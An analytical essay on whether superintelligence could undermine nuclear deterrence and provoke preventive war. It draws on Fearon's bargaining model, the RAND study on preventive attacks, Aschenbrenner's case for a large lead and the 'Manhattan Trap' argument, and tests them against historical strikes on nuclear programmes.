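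Someone can always imagine a stronger AI. Fearon argues that if people may assume an AI with any power that physics permits, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to get such power first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it.

He finds it more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do. It could not break the laws of physics or predict a coin toss made in private, so a commander who chooses among several plans at random can keep the choice hidden at least until the order goes out. But a good enough sensor could still find a submarine whose route was chosen by coin toss, because randomisation prevents only prediction, not observation.

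Limited information also constrains advanced AI. Nobody can collect enough detail about the hidden interactions that shape a war to forecast them exactly. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a related point about chaotic systems, in which tiny uncertainties grow until no intelligence could predict what happens next. This limits long-range forecasts more than submarine searches, since a hunter mainly needs to know where a submarine is now.

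Fearon's best argument is that no state could realistically test a disarming strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right against an enemy trying hard to hide and deceive. People can run an air-traffic system every day and correct its faults, but a state would get only one attempt at a disarming strike. AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would include guesses about whatever the enemy had concealed. In the table's terms, the attacker would need to know that its chance of destroying each launcher was 0.999 rather than 0.99, and no peacetime exercise could establish that. A president who had watched an AI system be right about everything else for a year might trust it anyway, but would be risking the country's survival if it was wrong.

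In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist uses computer science to reach a similar conclusion, and Fearon says he generally agrees with Geist. According to *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), the book argues that some sensor data will be faulty or planted by the enemy, and that deciding which data to ignore requires a theory that the data alone cannot supply. It also argues that adding more data makes the calculation harder, and that the work can grow faster than the available computing power.

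Geist expects AI to help the side that is hiding. He imagines "fog-of-war machines", which Insight Turkey describes as systems combining deepfakes, false signals and other deceptions to exploit an enemy's blind spots. The defender has an advantage because it can test its tricks on its own forces, while the attacker has to guess what those tricks are.

The argument from deception is more convincing than the one from computation. Lin points out that the computational result applies to the worst case, and finding an approximate answer often takes far less work. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, also thinks such computational arguments rest on many questionable premises. Still, an enemy with good decoys will try to create the worst case, and an approximate answer that misses one submarine could be disastrous.

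### The case that a superintelligence could succeed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead in superintelligence would probably be decisive even against nuclear weapons. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would then mean "complete dominance", and he finds it plausible that a few months would be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

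Aschenbrenner's historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a lead of twenty to thirty years in military technology lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the official American survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one of its mobile missile launchers. Aschenbrenner could reply that a lead of a century would be worth far more than a lead of thirty years.

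Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang distinguish two kinds of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as cyberattacks that destroy their infrastructure, while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance and have its rivals at its mercy. Fearon argues mainly against the second. He accepts that AI could make conventional forces much more effective and create new ways to harm a country from a distance.

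Hendrycks and his co-authors name some weapons that might bring a strategic monopoly, such as a missile shield or a way to make the oceans transparent. They also allow for "unknown unknowns", weapons nobody can foresee, and compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a reason to expect surprises. Physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, and human groups have often prevailed with much smaller advantages in science and planning. An Aztec strategist could not have reliably listed what the Spaniards were unable to do, and people today may be no better able to list what a superintelligence could not do.

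Fearon would call this Calvinball, and neither side seems able to refute the other. If nobody can put limits on what a superintelligence could do, there are no grounds for confidence either that deterrence will survive or that it will fail. But an attacker would need to be certain that its weapon would work, and this favours Fearon, because a weapon nobody can imagine today would also be untested against a nuclear power.

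The speed of AI progress may matter more than the ultimate limits of intelligence, because Fearon's countermeasures take time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a hypothetical in which the United States acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. The United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first. In reality, each side's weapons improved slowly enough for the other to protect its deterrent.

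An intelligence explosion might not leave a country enough time to adapt its nuclear forces. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Decoys are much quicker to build, and an attacker that needed thousands of new satellites or interceptors would also need time to build them, during which its rival could see the buildup.

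The worst case for the defender is an advance in software that gets more out of intelligence the attacker has already collected. It would require no visible construction, so the defender might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. Winter-Levy thinks this could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability" in a fast takeoff. Even then, the attacker's armed forces would have to rewrite their plans and rehearse them without alarming the defender, and its leaders would have to be willing to use nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

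### Why a mistaken fear could still be dangerous

Even if Fearon is right, governments could believe otherwise and act on that belief. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND who wrote another chapter of the volume edited at RAND and Perry World House, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that a reason to start a war could arise even before the technology exists.

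A state that feared its deterrent was at risk would probably begin by changing its own forces. Russia has already done so in response to American missile defences, although these could not stop a full-scale Russian attack. Fearon thinks Russia worked on Poseidon partly because it was worried about these defences and about the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited them.

The simplest response is a **larger arsenal**, with more launchers and more decoys. This makes an attack harder, for the reason shown in the example with 300 launchers, but it is expensive, and the rival may take it as preparation for an attack. If Pimpale is right about costs, it would also be a losing strategy for a country behind in AI, since each new launcher could cost more than the weapons needed to defeat it.

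**Launch on warning** is quicker to adopt. A state that fires its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack does not need those missiles to survive the attack. But its leaders have only minutes to decide, and they depend on the sensors being right. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that, as states move towards this posture, they will have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

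Horowitz describes another reason states might adopt the same posture. If AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch on warning or **pre-delegation**, which gives commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. Pre-delegation would protect the deterrent against an attack on the capital, but it would increase the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

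A state could go further and automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites a 2019 proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued that faster and stealthier weapons might force the United States to develop an automated response system based on AI. Smaller changes carry risks too, and Winter-Levy notes that mobile launchers are more likely to have accidents if their crews drive faster to avoid detection.

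Some of these measures could make states safer. AI that recognised a missile launch sooner would give a leader more time to think, and uncrewed submarines that stayed at sea for months could make a small arsenal harder to destroy. Horowitz sees plausible arguments on both sides and almost no evidence yet to settle them. He considers only particular military uses of AI and leaves out AGI.

His main conclusion is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in dangerous ways. If so, the risk is highest when a state has few weapons or doubts they would survive an attack, even if no rival could destroy them all.

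## Why a state might attack before a rival pulls ahead

A state that expects a rival to pull far ahead might attack because the rival cannot bind itself not to use its future power. This is called the **commitment problem**. Both sides should prefer a deal to a war, which would destroy much of what they are arguing over. The rival could promise to respect the other state's borders, trade and government, however capable its own AI became. But it would have to keep that promise later, when it was much stronger and would lose little by breaking it.

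The standard account comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which explains why a declining state might attack a rising rival even if neither is aggressive, mistaken or badly informed. The two states agree about who would win a war today and who would win one later, and each knows that the other would rather not fight. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it does not expect to be invaded. In Fearon's example, the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had conquered Saudi Arabia after Kuwait, but controlling so much oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

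Fearon finds a similar fear in Germany before the First World War. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and expected Russia to press harder in the Balkans, at the expense of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to avoid a German attack by promising to hold back. But the promise was not worth proposing, because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would be tempted to break it and that Austria would have to put up with the result. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk one.

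### When attacking pays

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize, such as influence over a region, in each of an endless series of periods. Holding the whole prize for one period is worth 1. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Both states value later periods less, so they multiply a period's value by δ, a number between 0 and 1, for each period they have to wait. Holding the whole prize forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9.

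The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ now and with a higher probability, p₂, from the next period on. War costs the declining state c. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.

If it waits, the best offer it can get now is the whole prize for this period, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will use its new strength and leave the declining state only as much as it could get by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most

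1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].

Attacking pays when it is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both amounts by 1 − δ and collecting the terms gives Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²c.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and the rising state's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.95. The whole future prize is worth 10, so attacking now is worth 5 − c to the declining state. If it waits and is offered all of this period's prize, it gets 1 now and at worst nothing later, so waiting is worth at least 1. Attacking is therefore better only if the war costs less than 4, or 40% of the value of the whole future prize. The formula gives a limit of 35.5, since its left side is 0.355. That limit is too high because the formula doesn't cap the rising state's demand in the next period, p₂ + (1 − δ)c, which exceeds that period's whole prize once c is above 0.5.

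The table below applies the same reasoning to smaller jumps. The rising state starts with an even chance of winning, and δ is again 0.9.

| Rising state's chance of winning next period | Attacking pays if war costs less than |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | Never pays |
| 0.56 | 0.4 |
| 0.58 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 4 |

With a rise of only 0.05, the declining state does better to wait even if it would suffer no losses from fighting. Attacking would be worth 5. Waiting can be worth 5.05, because the state can get the prize now, worth 1, and a position worth 4.5 in the next period, which counts for 4.05 today. When the shift is this gradual, the rising state can always prevent an attack by conceding enough of the prize while it is still weak. It could go from 0.5 to 0.95 in nine steps of 0.05 without ever giving the declining state a reason to attack. If the same shift happens in one period, attacking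 is better for the declining state whenever its losses from fighting would be below 4.

The speed of a shift in power therefore matters as well as its size. On this theory, the main danger of an intelligence explosion is that the balance could shift a long way before the two sides have time to reach even one new settlement. A larger shift also gives a stronger reason to attack. If war means a loss of 1, attacking beats waiting by only 0.3 when the rising state's chance of winning goes to 0.60, but by 3 when it goes to 0.95.

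Large enough expected losses from war can preserve peace however fast power shifts, and nuclear retaliation would cause very large losses. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021), which models trade wars, shows the same pattern. Preventive war becomes more likely when the shift in power is larger or the losses from war are smaller, and large enough losses remove the incentive to attack. A nuclear-armed rival that may have a decisive AI advantage in two years can already retaliate, so attacking it now would be extremely dangerous.

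But c measures the losses from war relative to the value of what is at stake. If two states are arguing about influence over a region, losing several cities is far worse than losing the argument. A government that expects to lose its independence might not think losing those cities is so much worse. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think such a government could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its survival.

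### Doubt, delay and striking first in a crisis

In Fearon's model, states know exactly when and how far the balance of power will shift, but nobody knows this about AI. Suppose the declining state thinks its rival's probability of winning a war might jump from 0.5 to 0.95, and that otherwise nothing will change. If war costs 1, attacking now is worthwhile only if the state thinks the jump is more than 17% likely. If war costs 3, it has to think the jump is more than 44% likely. Uncertainty therefore makes attacking less attractive in this example, though an anxious government could easily think the jump is more than 17% likely.

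RAND has also published a paper on preventive action against AI programmes, listed in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* (geopolitical risks in a race to AGI). It argues that uncertainty about the danger could make an attack more or less likely. A leader who cannot rule out the worst may feel strong pressure to act, but may also refuse to take a great risk when the size and timing of the danger are unknown.

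The model also assumes that a war settles the dispute permanently, but an attack on an AI programme probably would not. Bombing a data centre destroys chips and buildings, but not the researchers' knowledge or copies of the models stored elsewhere. If a strike in the example only postpones the jump by two periods, the declining state can gain at most the whole prize for those periods, worth about 1.7 today, so striking is worthwhile only if it loses less than that by doing so. The delay would be worth more if the attacker could use it to catch up, and a cyberattack might do the attacker much less harm than a war.

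Fearon mentions that a rising state can have an interest in limiting its new strength or giving some of it away, because it may then avoid being attacked. European powers that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let others take compensating gains for this reason. Sharing AI or computing power with a rival could serve the same purpose, if the leading state were willing.

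Pre-emptive attack has its own version of the commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking first gives a state a 0.7 chance of winning, and waiting to be attacked gives it a 0.4 chance, the gap is 0.3. No agreement is self-enforcing if the two sides' combined costs of war are less than 0.3 of the prize. The political scientist Robert Powell refined Fearon's theory and showed that the same basic mechanism is at work in preventive and pre-emptive war (Powell (2006)).

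Fearon considers preventive motives the more common of the two. He notes that even in July 1914, European leaders did not reason like the gunslingers, despite their extreme views about the advantage of attacking first. His expectations for nuclear powers with AGI differ somewhat. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he guesses that a leader who believed AI had improved the prospects of a nuclear first strike would still be unlikely to plan one in cold blood. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

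### Why rivals would doubt a promise about AI

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure rivals who thought American AI would soon give the country a decisive strategic advantage. The worst fear would be what Patell and Guest call "trampling", in which America uses its superiority to threaten a rival's survival. They find it hard to make a promise of restraint credible in the extreme case where everyone is certain the advantage is coming.

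Governments usually make a promise believable by arranging to lose something if they break it, and the loss has to be greater than anything they could gain. Otherwise an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it was strong enough to do as it liked. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial for a country whose economy had grown many times larger because of AI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Governments also normally hold each other to their word by threatening to withhold future cooperation, but that threat would be much weaker against a state that no longer needed the others.

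Intentions can change too. The officials who made the promise may leave office, or may want different things once dominance is within reach. A rival could therefore believe that the current American government means well and still want to stop its AI programme. This goes beyond Fearon's model, in which motives never change.

American companies, not the government, are building the leading AI systems, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would reassure foreign governments much. After AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned British laboratory DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. A private company's success could alarm a rival government even if Washington had no part in it.

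In practice, rivals would probably have several doubts at once, such as whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States will be the one to get it, and whether it would want to use it to trample them. Suppose a rival gives each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. It would then think it had a 12.5% chance of being trampled, which is below the 17% at which attacking became worthwhile in the example with a war cost of 1. If it gave each a 60% chance, its estimate would rise to about 22%, and it would attack. Small changes in a rival's beliefs can therefore determine whether it attacks when it is near the threshold, which is why Patell and Guest think even partial reassurance could prevent a war.

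### The RAND study of preventive attack

RAND published the most detailed application of these ideas to AI, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves or to deny them to rivals. They don't judge whether AGI is coming soon, but examine the political consequences if it is. They identify the variables that make preventive war more likely, then examine three scenarios in which the pressure to attack could lead to military action. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

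Burdette and Demelash, quoted in Clark's AI research newsletter *Import AI 430* (2025), list four variables that affect how likely an attack is. One is the expected shift in the balance of power, including how quickly it happens and how long it lasts. The shift corresponds to the difference between p₁ and p₂ in Fearon's model. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to rapidly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the first-mover advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, leaders who are behind can reasonably hope to catch up.

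A state's decision to attack also depends on how well the available methods of prevention would work, which Fearon's model leaves out. An attacker has to find the important parts of a rival's AI programme and disable them for long enough to matter. The study also considers the drawbacks of each method. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development over many protected data centres with spare capacity, so that no attack on a few sites could stop it. A limited strike would then be less effective, and the attacker would have to plan a bigger and more dangerous one.

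Their remaining variable is whether leaders think a conflict with the rival is inevitable. Leaders may expect a war, or they may expect the rival to make demands they could not accept once it is stronger. In Fearon's model a stronger state always uses its bargaining power, so the declining state knows what to expect, but real governments have to judge whether a rival would use it. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few people in London thought the Americans would use their power to destroy Britain.

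One possible explanation for the finding about monopolies is that a state attacking to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, perhaps about a technology that nobody has yet seen work, while a state that holds one knows what AGI can do. The holder may also expect its AGI to make an attack on the rival cheaper and more effective. But it has less to fear than a state that is about to lose the race, and it can wait. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly. The finding also only compares two outcomes that Burdette and Demelash consider unlikely.

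Experts disagree widely about the overall risk. Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash of RAND at the low end and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues are closer to the RAND view because they doubt that a state could eliminate a rival's AI programme.

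RAND's low estimate is convincing for leaders who think about AI roughly as most did in 2025, but less so for leaders who have watched an intelligence explosion begin. Burdette and Demelash acknowledge that leaders might risk an attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and that force could prevent this without causing a general war. The estimate therefore depends on how many leaders come to hold both beliefs. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, would presumably say that leaders will soon have more reason to hold the first.

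### Belief, and the forms an attack could take

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that the AI race would lead to more wars only if it made some leaders more interested in using force, whether from fear, overconfidence or confusion, and deterrence then failed. Much writing on AI and war deals only with leaders' motives. But a leader who is terrified of a rival's AI may still decide that an attack would not work or would not be worth the losses.

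In Mueller's account, both steps depend on what leaders believe, so a government could attack a programme that was years from success, or ignore one that was weeks away. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumes that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Leaders will think they have plenty of time if they share those expectations, but not if they share the AI Futures Project's.

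Mueller distinguishes preventive attacks by their purpose. A state that is behind may attack to halt or slow a rival that seems about to win, perhaps because it thinks its survival or great-power status is at stake. A state that already has AGI may attack to keep its advantage.

The means of attack differ mainly in how easily the victim can tell who was responsible. Covert methods, such as a cyberattack, sabotaging a power supply or assassinating a leading researcher, are more tempting than a missile strike on a data centre because the victim may not know whom to punish. But they would probably achieve less. If a cyberattack delayed the rival by only a few weeks, the attacker would have to choose between giving up and doing something much more visible.

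A state can discourage attacks in three ways, according to Mueller:

- It can protect its AI programme, by hiding or reinforcing its facilities and making them easier to replace, so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed.
- It can threaten to retaliate. This works badly against covert attacks, and a threat of massive retaliation for a small one may not be believable.
- It can reassure a rival or offer it something, such as openness about its AI or a share in the technology, so that the rival has more to lose by attacking.

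Hiding a data centre protects it, but a rival that cannot see what is happening inside may assume that its owner is about to pull ahead. Some strategists favour a standing threat to sabotage rivals' AI projects, a scheme known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Mueller also points out that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking American AI. They might be content to let American companies pay to find out what is possible, and then follow quickly. A government with that strategy would have little reason to fear a short American lead, as long as it could copy the important advances.

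### What states have done before

Nuclear programmes are the closest historical test, because states have often expected a rival's first bomb to change the balance of power. Those states have usually considered an attack and decided against it.

In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered striking China's nuclear programme. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and in July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest. In 1964 a State Department study by Robert Johnson concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify an attack that risked serious political damage or carried high military risks. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked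 strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

This fits the theory well. China's first bomb was a sudden event, but it shifted the balance of power slowly. China did not deploy a missile that could reach the continental United States until the early 1980s, so the United States had more than fifteen years to adjust. The Soviet Union, which shared a long border with China, had more reason to worry. During border fighting in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear sites. By then China had some nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

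On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, it was already fighting a war with Iran, and the most important part of its programme was a single building above ground. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, saw an Iraqi bomb as a threat to his country's existence. In the terms of Fearon's model, he expected a large, sudden shift in power and could attack without losing much.

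After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq moved to a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or led Saddam Hussein to try harder to build one. If a government bombed a rival's data centres, the rival might similarly respond by spending more on AI and hiding the work better.

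In the most recent case, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and other targets on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex near Isfahan. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. Iranian missiles killed around thirty people in Israel, a serious loss but far smaller than a nuclear power could have inflicted. The first attack did not settle the matter, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again eight months later, on 28 February 2026.

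In these cases the attackers already had nuclear weapons or, in Israel's case, almost certainly did. They were trying to keep their advantage over targets that did not yet have the bomb, which is consistent with RAND's finding about monopolies. Attacks to stop a rival from getting the bomb first are harder to find. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in Norway in 1943 because they feared a German bomb, but they were already at war with Germany and had little to lose by attacking.

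No state has made a preventive attack on the nuclear programme of a rival that already had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so the historical record is mostly reassuring about the risk of a war between them over AI. But the record is small, and none of these programmes threatened to transform the balance of power within months. American officials would have feared a Chinese bomb much more in 1964 if they had expected China to overtake the United States by 1965.

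In March, during the 2026 war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a state will treat commercial data centres in third countries as legitimate targets, and that it can hit them. But Iran was already at war, and the attacks do not show that it was trying to stop anyone from developing AGI.

Some American analysts now openly discuss preventive attacks. *Quick Luddite Notes*, a blog, quotes a South China Morning Post report on an online event with Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official. Stokes said the United States should prepare for scenarios in which it would need extreme measures, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres, to stop China from reaching AGI first. He wants the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies to begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify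 such measures. They would also have to choose targets and weapons, and judge whether a strike would lead to a general war with China.

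## Whether a large lead would keep the peace

The fear of falling behind can push a state towards war, yet some people who worry about the AI race want one side to be far ahead. They think a close race is the most dangerous kind, because both sides have to hurry and neither can stop to fix a dangerous system without risking falling behind.

### The case for a wide lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead of China, partly for safety. A developer may need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. It could use some of a two-year lead to do this, but with only a two-month lead it would almost certainly keep racing, for fear of what China was about to do.

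Aschenbrenner's other reason for wanting a large American lead is that he thinks it could keep the peace. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology because it had no better option. He thinks an earlier treaty would be very unstable, because a state could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few months.

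Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a lead so that developers can slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, as Bauschard explains in *The Race to What?* (2026). Beyond that, Chinese projects could overtake them. Amodei therefore wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China. He expects this to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

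How much the lead would let the United States slow down depends on how people measure it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in research at only a few months, but the lead in AI computing power at about nine to one. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. The American company could then match the Chinese company's pace with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that the lead would help little if China can steal the models.

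Even a well-protected lead may be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States is ahead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China anyway. Trying to stay ahead may also use up some of the time it is meant to provide, because a leading company speeds up the whole field, as Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

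### Parity and preponderance

In *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that a large lead in power helps prevent war, and that a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger is catching up with the dominant power. When one state is far stronger, the weaker one does not dare to attack, and the stronger one can usually get what it wants without fighting. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested this in *The War Ledger* (1980) using the leading powers from 1870 to 1975. They found war in five of the ten cases in which two rivals were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten cases.

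Twenty cases is a small sample, and other scholars expect the opposite. Balance-of-power theorists such as Kenneth Waltz think that when one state becomes too strong, others will fear it and will arm or form alliances against it.

Robert Powell showed in a 1996 paper why neither an even balance of power nor a large lead is safe in itself. In his model, war is least likely when each side's share of the benefits matches its share of the power. Suppose two states each hold half of a disputed prize and have an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.2 of the prize's value by fighting, whoever won. Fighting is worth 0.3 to each state, less than the half it already has. If AI raises one state's chance of winning to 0.9, fighting becomes worth 0.7 to that state, so it can credibly demand at least that much. Fighting becomes worth −0.1 to its rival, so the rival does better to give way.

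In this example, the large lead keeps the peace only if the rival gives up at least two-fifths of what it had and recognises how far behind it is. If the rival believes the leader's chance of winning is only 0.6, it will think fighting is worth only 0.4 to the leader, assume the demand is a bluff and refuse. If the rival has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, the leader gains much less from being ahead. Once retaliation raises the leader's losses to 0.5, fighting is worth only 0.4 to it, so it is better off keeping the half it already has.

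Misjudging who is ahead is a serious problem with AI because a country can lead in models and lag in using them. Organski and Kugler measured power by national output, which changes slowly and can be observed by both sides. If two governments looked at different measures of AI, each could conclude that it was ahead, and neither would see a reason to concede anything.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence and argue that they make the race self-defeating. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

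1. Superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage. This requires a very rapid leap in military capability, and the ability to defeat a nuclear deterrent.
2. States care most about their survival, and they understand what superintelligence could do.
3. The United States therefore cannot let China build it first.
4. For the same reasons, China and Russia cannot let the United States build it first.
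5. A rival that expects to lose the race therefore has reason to intervene before it ends, through cyberattacks, conventional strikes or even limited nuclear ones. It would risk American retaliation, but it might hope to keep the war limited, whereas losing the race would leave it permanently insecure.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then the United States would not need to race them. It might hide its progress, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to conceal. Or its rivals might believe they could still win, but that requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

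If China can steal American research, it can keep up, and the lead disappears. Better security could prevent that, but China would then have more reason to use force. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, which would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

A defender of racing can say that superintelligence will be useful but not decisive. China would then have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less to fear from coming second, which weakens the case for taking risks to win. Saying that the advantage will become decisive gradually doesn't help the defender much. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would then see this coming and have longer to copy the technology or stop the project.

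Rejecting the second step is more realistic, at least for now. An expert on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* describes the focus on AGI and superintelligence as particularly American. The United States might still want to get far ahead before China's leaders change their minds, since Aschenbrenner expects China to make an enormous effort once they do, although Katzke and Futerman argue that nobody needs to race an unaware rival. But Americans have to argue for a policy of getting far ahead in public, where Chinese officials can follow the debate. China's commerce ministry responded to Amodei's essay within two days.

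The defender gives up the least by rejecting the fifth step. China's leaders could believe that superintelligence would be decisive and still decide against an attack, which would fit Burdette and Demelash's low estimate of the risk of war. The defender must then explain why China would accept being at America's mercy rather than risk a war, when the United States is supposedly willing to take great risks to avoid being at China's mercy. One possible answer is that racing feels much less dangerous than bombing a nuclear power.

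Katzke and Futerman also dispute that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

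That result depends heavily on the low value assigned to winning alone. If winning were worth 8, a state would need to be more than 33% confident in its rival, and if it were worth 10 or more, no amount of confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman set the value low because they expect a race to create serious risks of war, AI escaping human control, and tyranny at home. Aschenbrenner would set it much higher for a state with a two-year lead. Most of the disagreement is about how well victory would turn out, which the game cannot determine.

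### Before, during and after the rise

People who argue about whether a lead is safe often have different periods in mind.

Before the lead is visible, rivals have nothing definite to react to. Governments can protect their data centres, talk to each other and set limits while nobody yet knows who the limits would hurt. This period may already be ending, because the American advantage in chips is public knowledge, even though the abilities of unreleased models are not.

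While the lead is growing, rivals can see that they are falling behind and still have time to act. Bauschard warns that the lead Americans regard as a safety margin could look to China like a shrinking chance to respond. Aschenbrenner largely agrees about this period. He expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous" at first, and explains in a footnote that states will want to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy can build missile defences or drone swarms.

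Organski's theory is most reassuring after the lead is secure, when an attack by the weaker side would be hopeless. Aschenbrenner is describing this period when he says that a lead would bring stability, while Katzke and Futerman are mostly describing the years before it.

The leader has to get through the second period to reach the third, and using the lead to work on safety makes the second period longer. Suppose the United States would need twelve months to turn a visible lead into a secure one. If it pauses for six months to make its AI safer, China has eighteen months to attack. The pause might reassure China, but only if China could verify it and believed that the work would not resume at full speed the next day.

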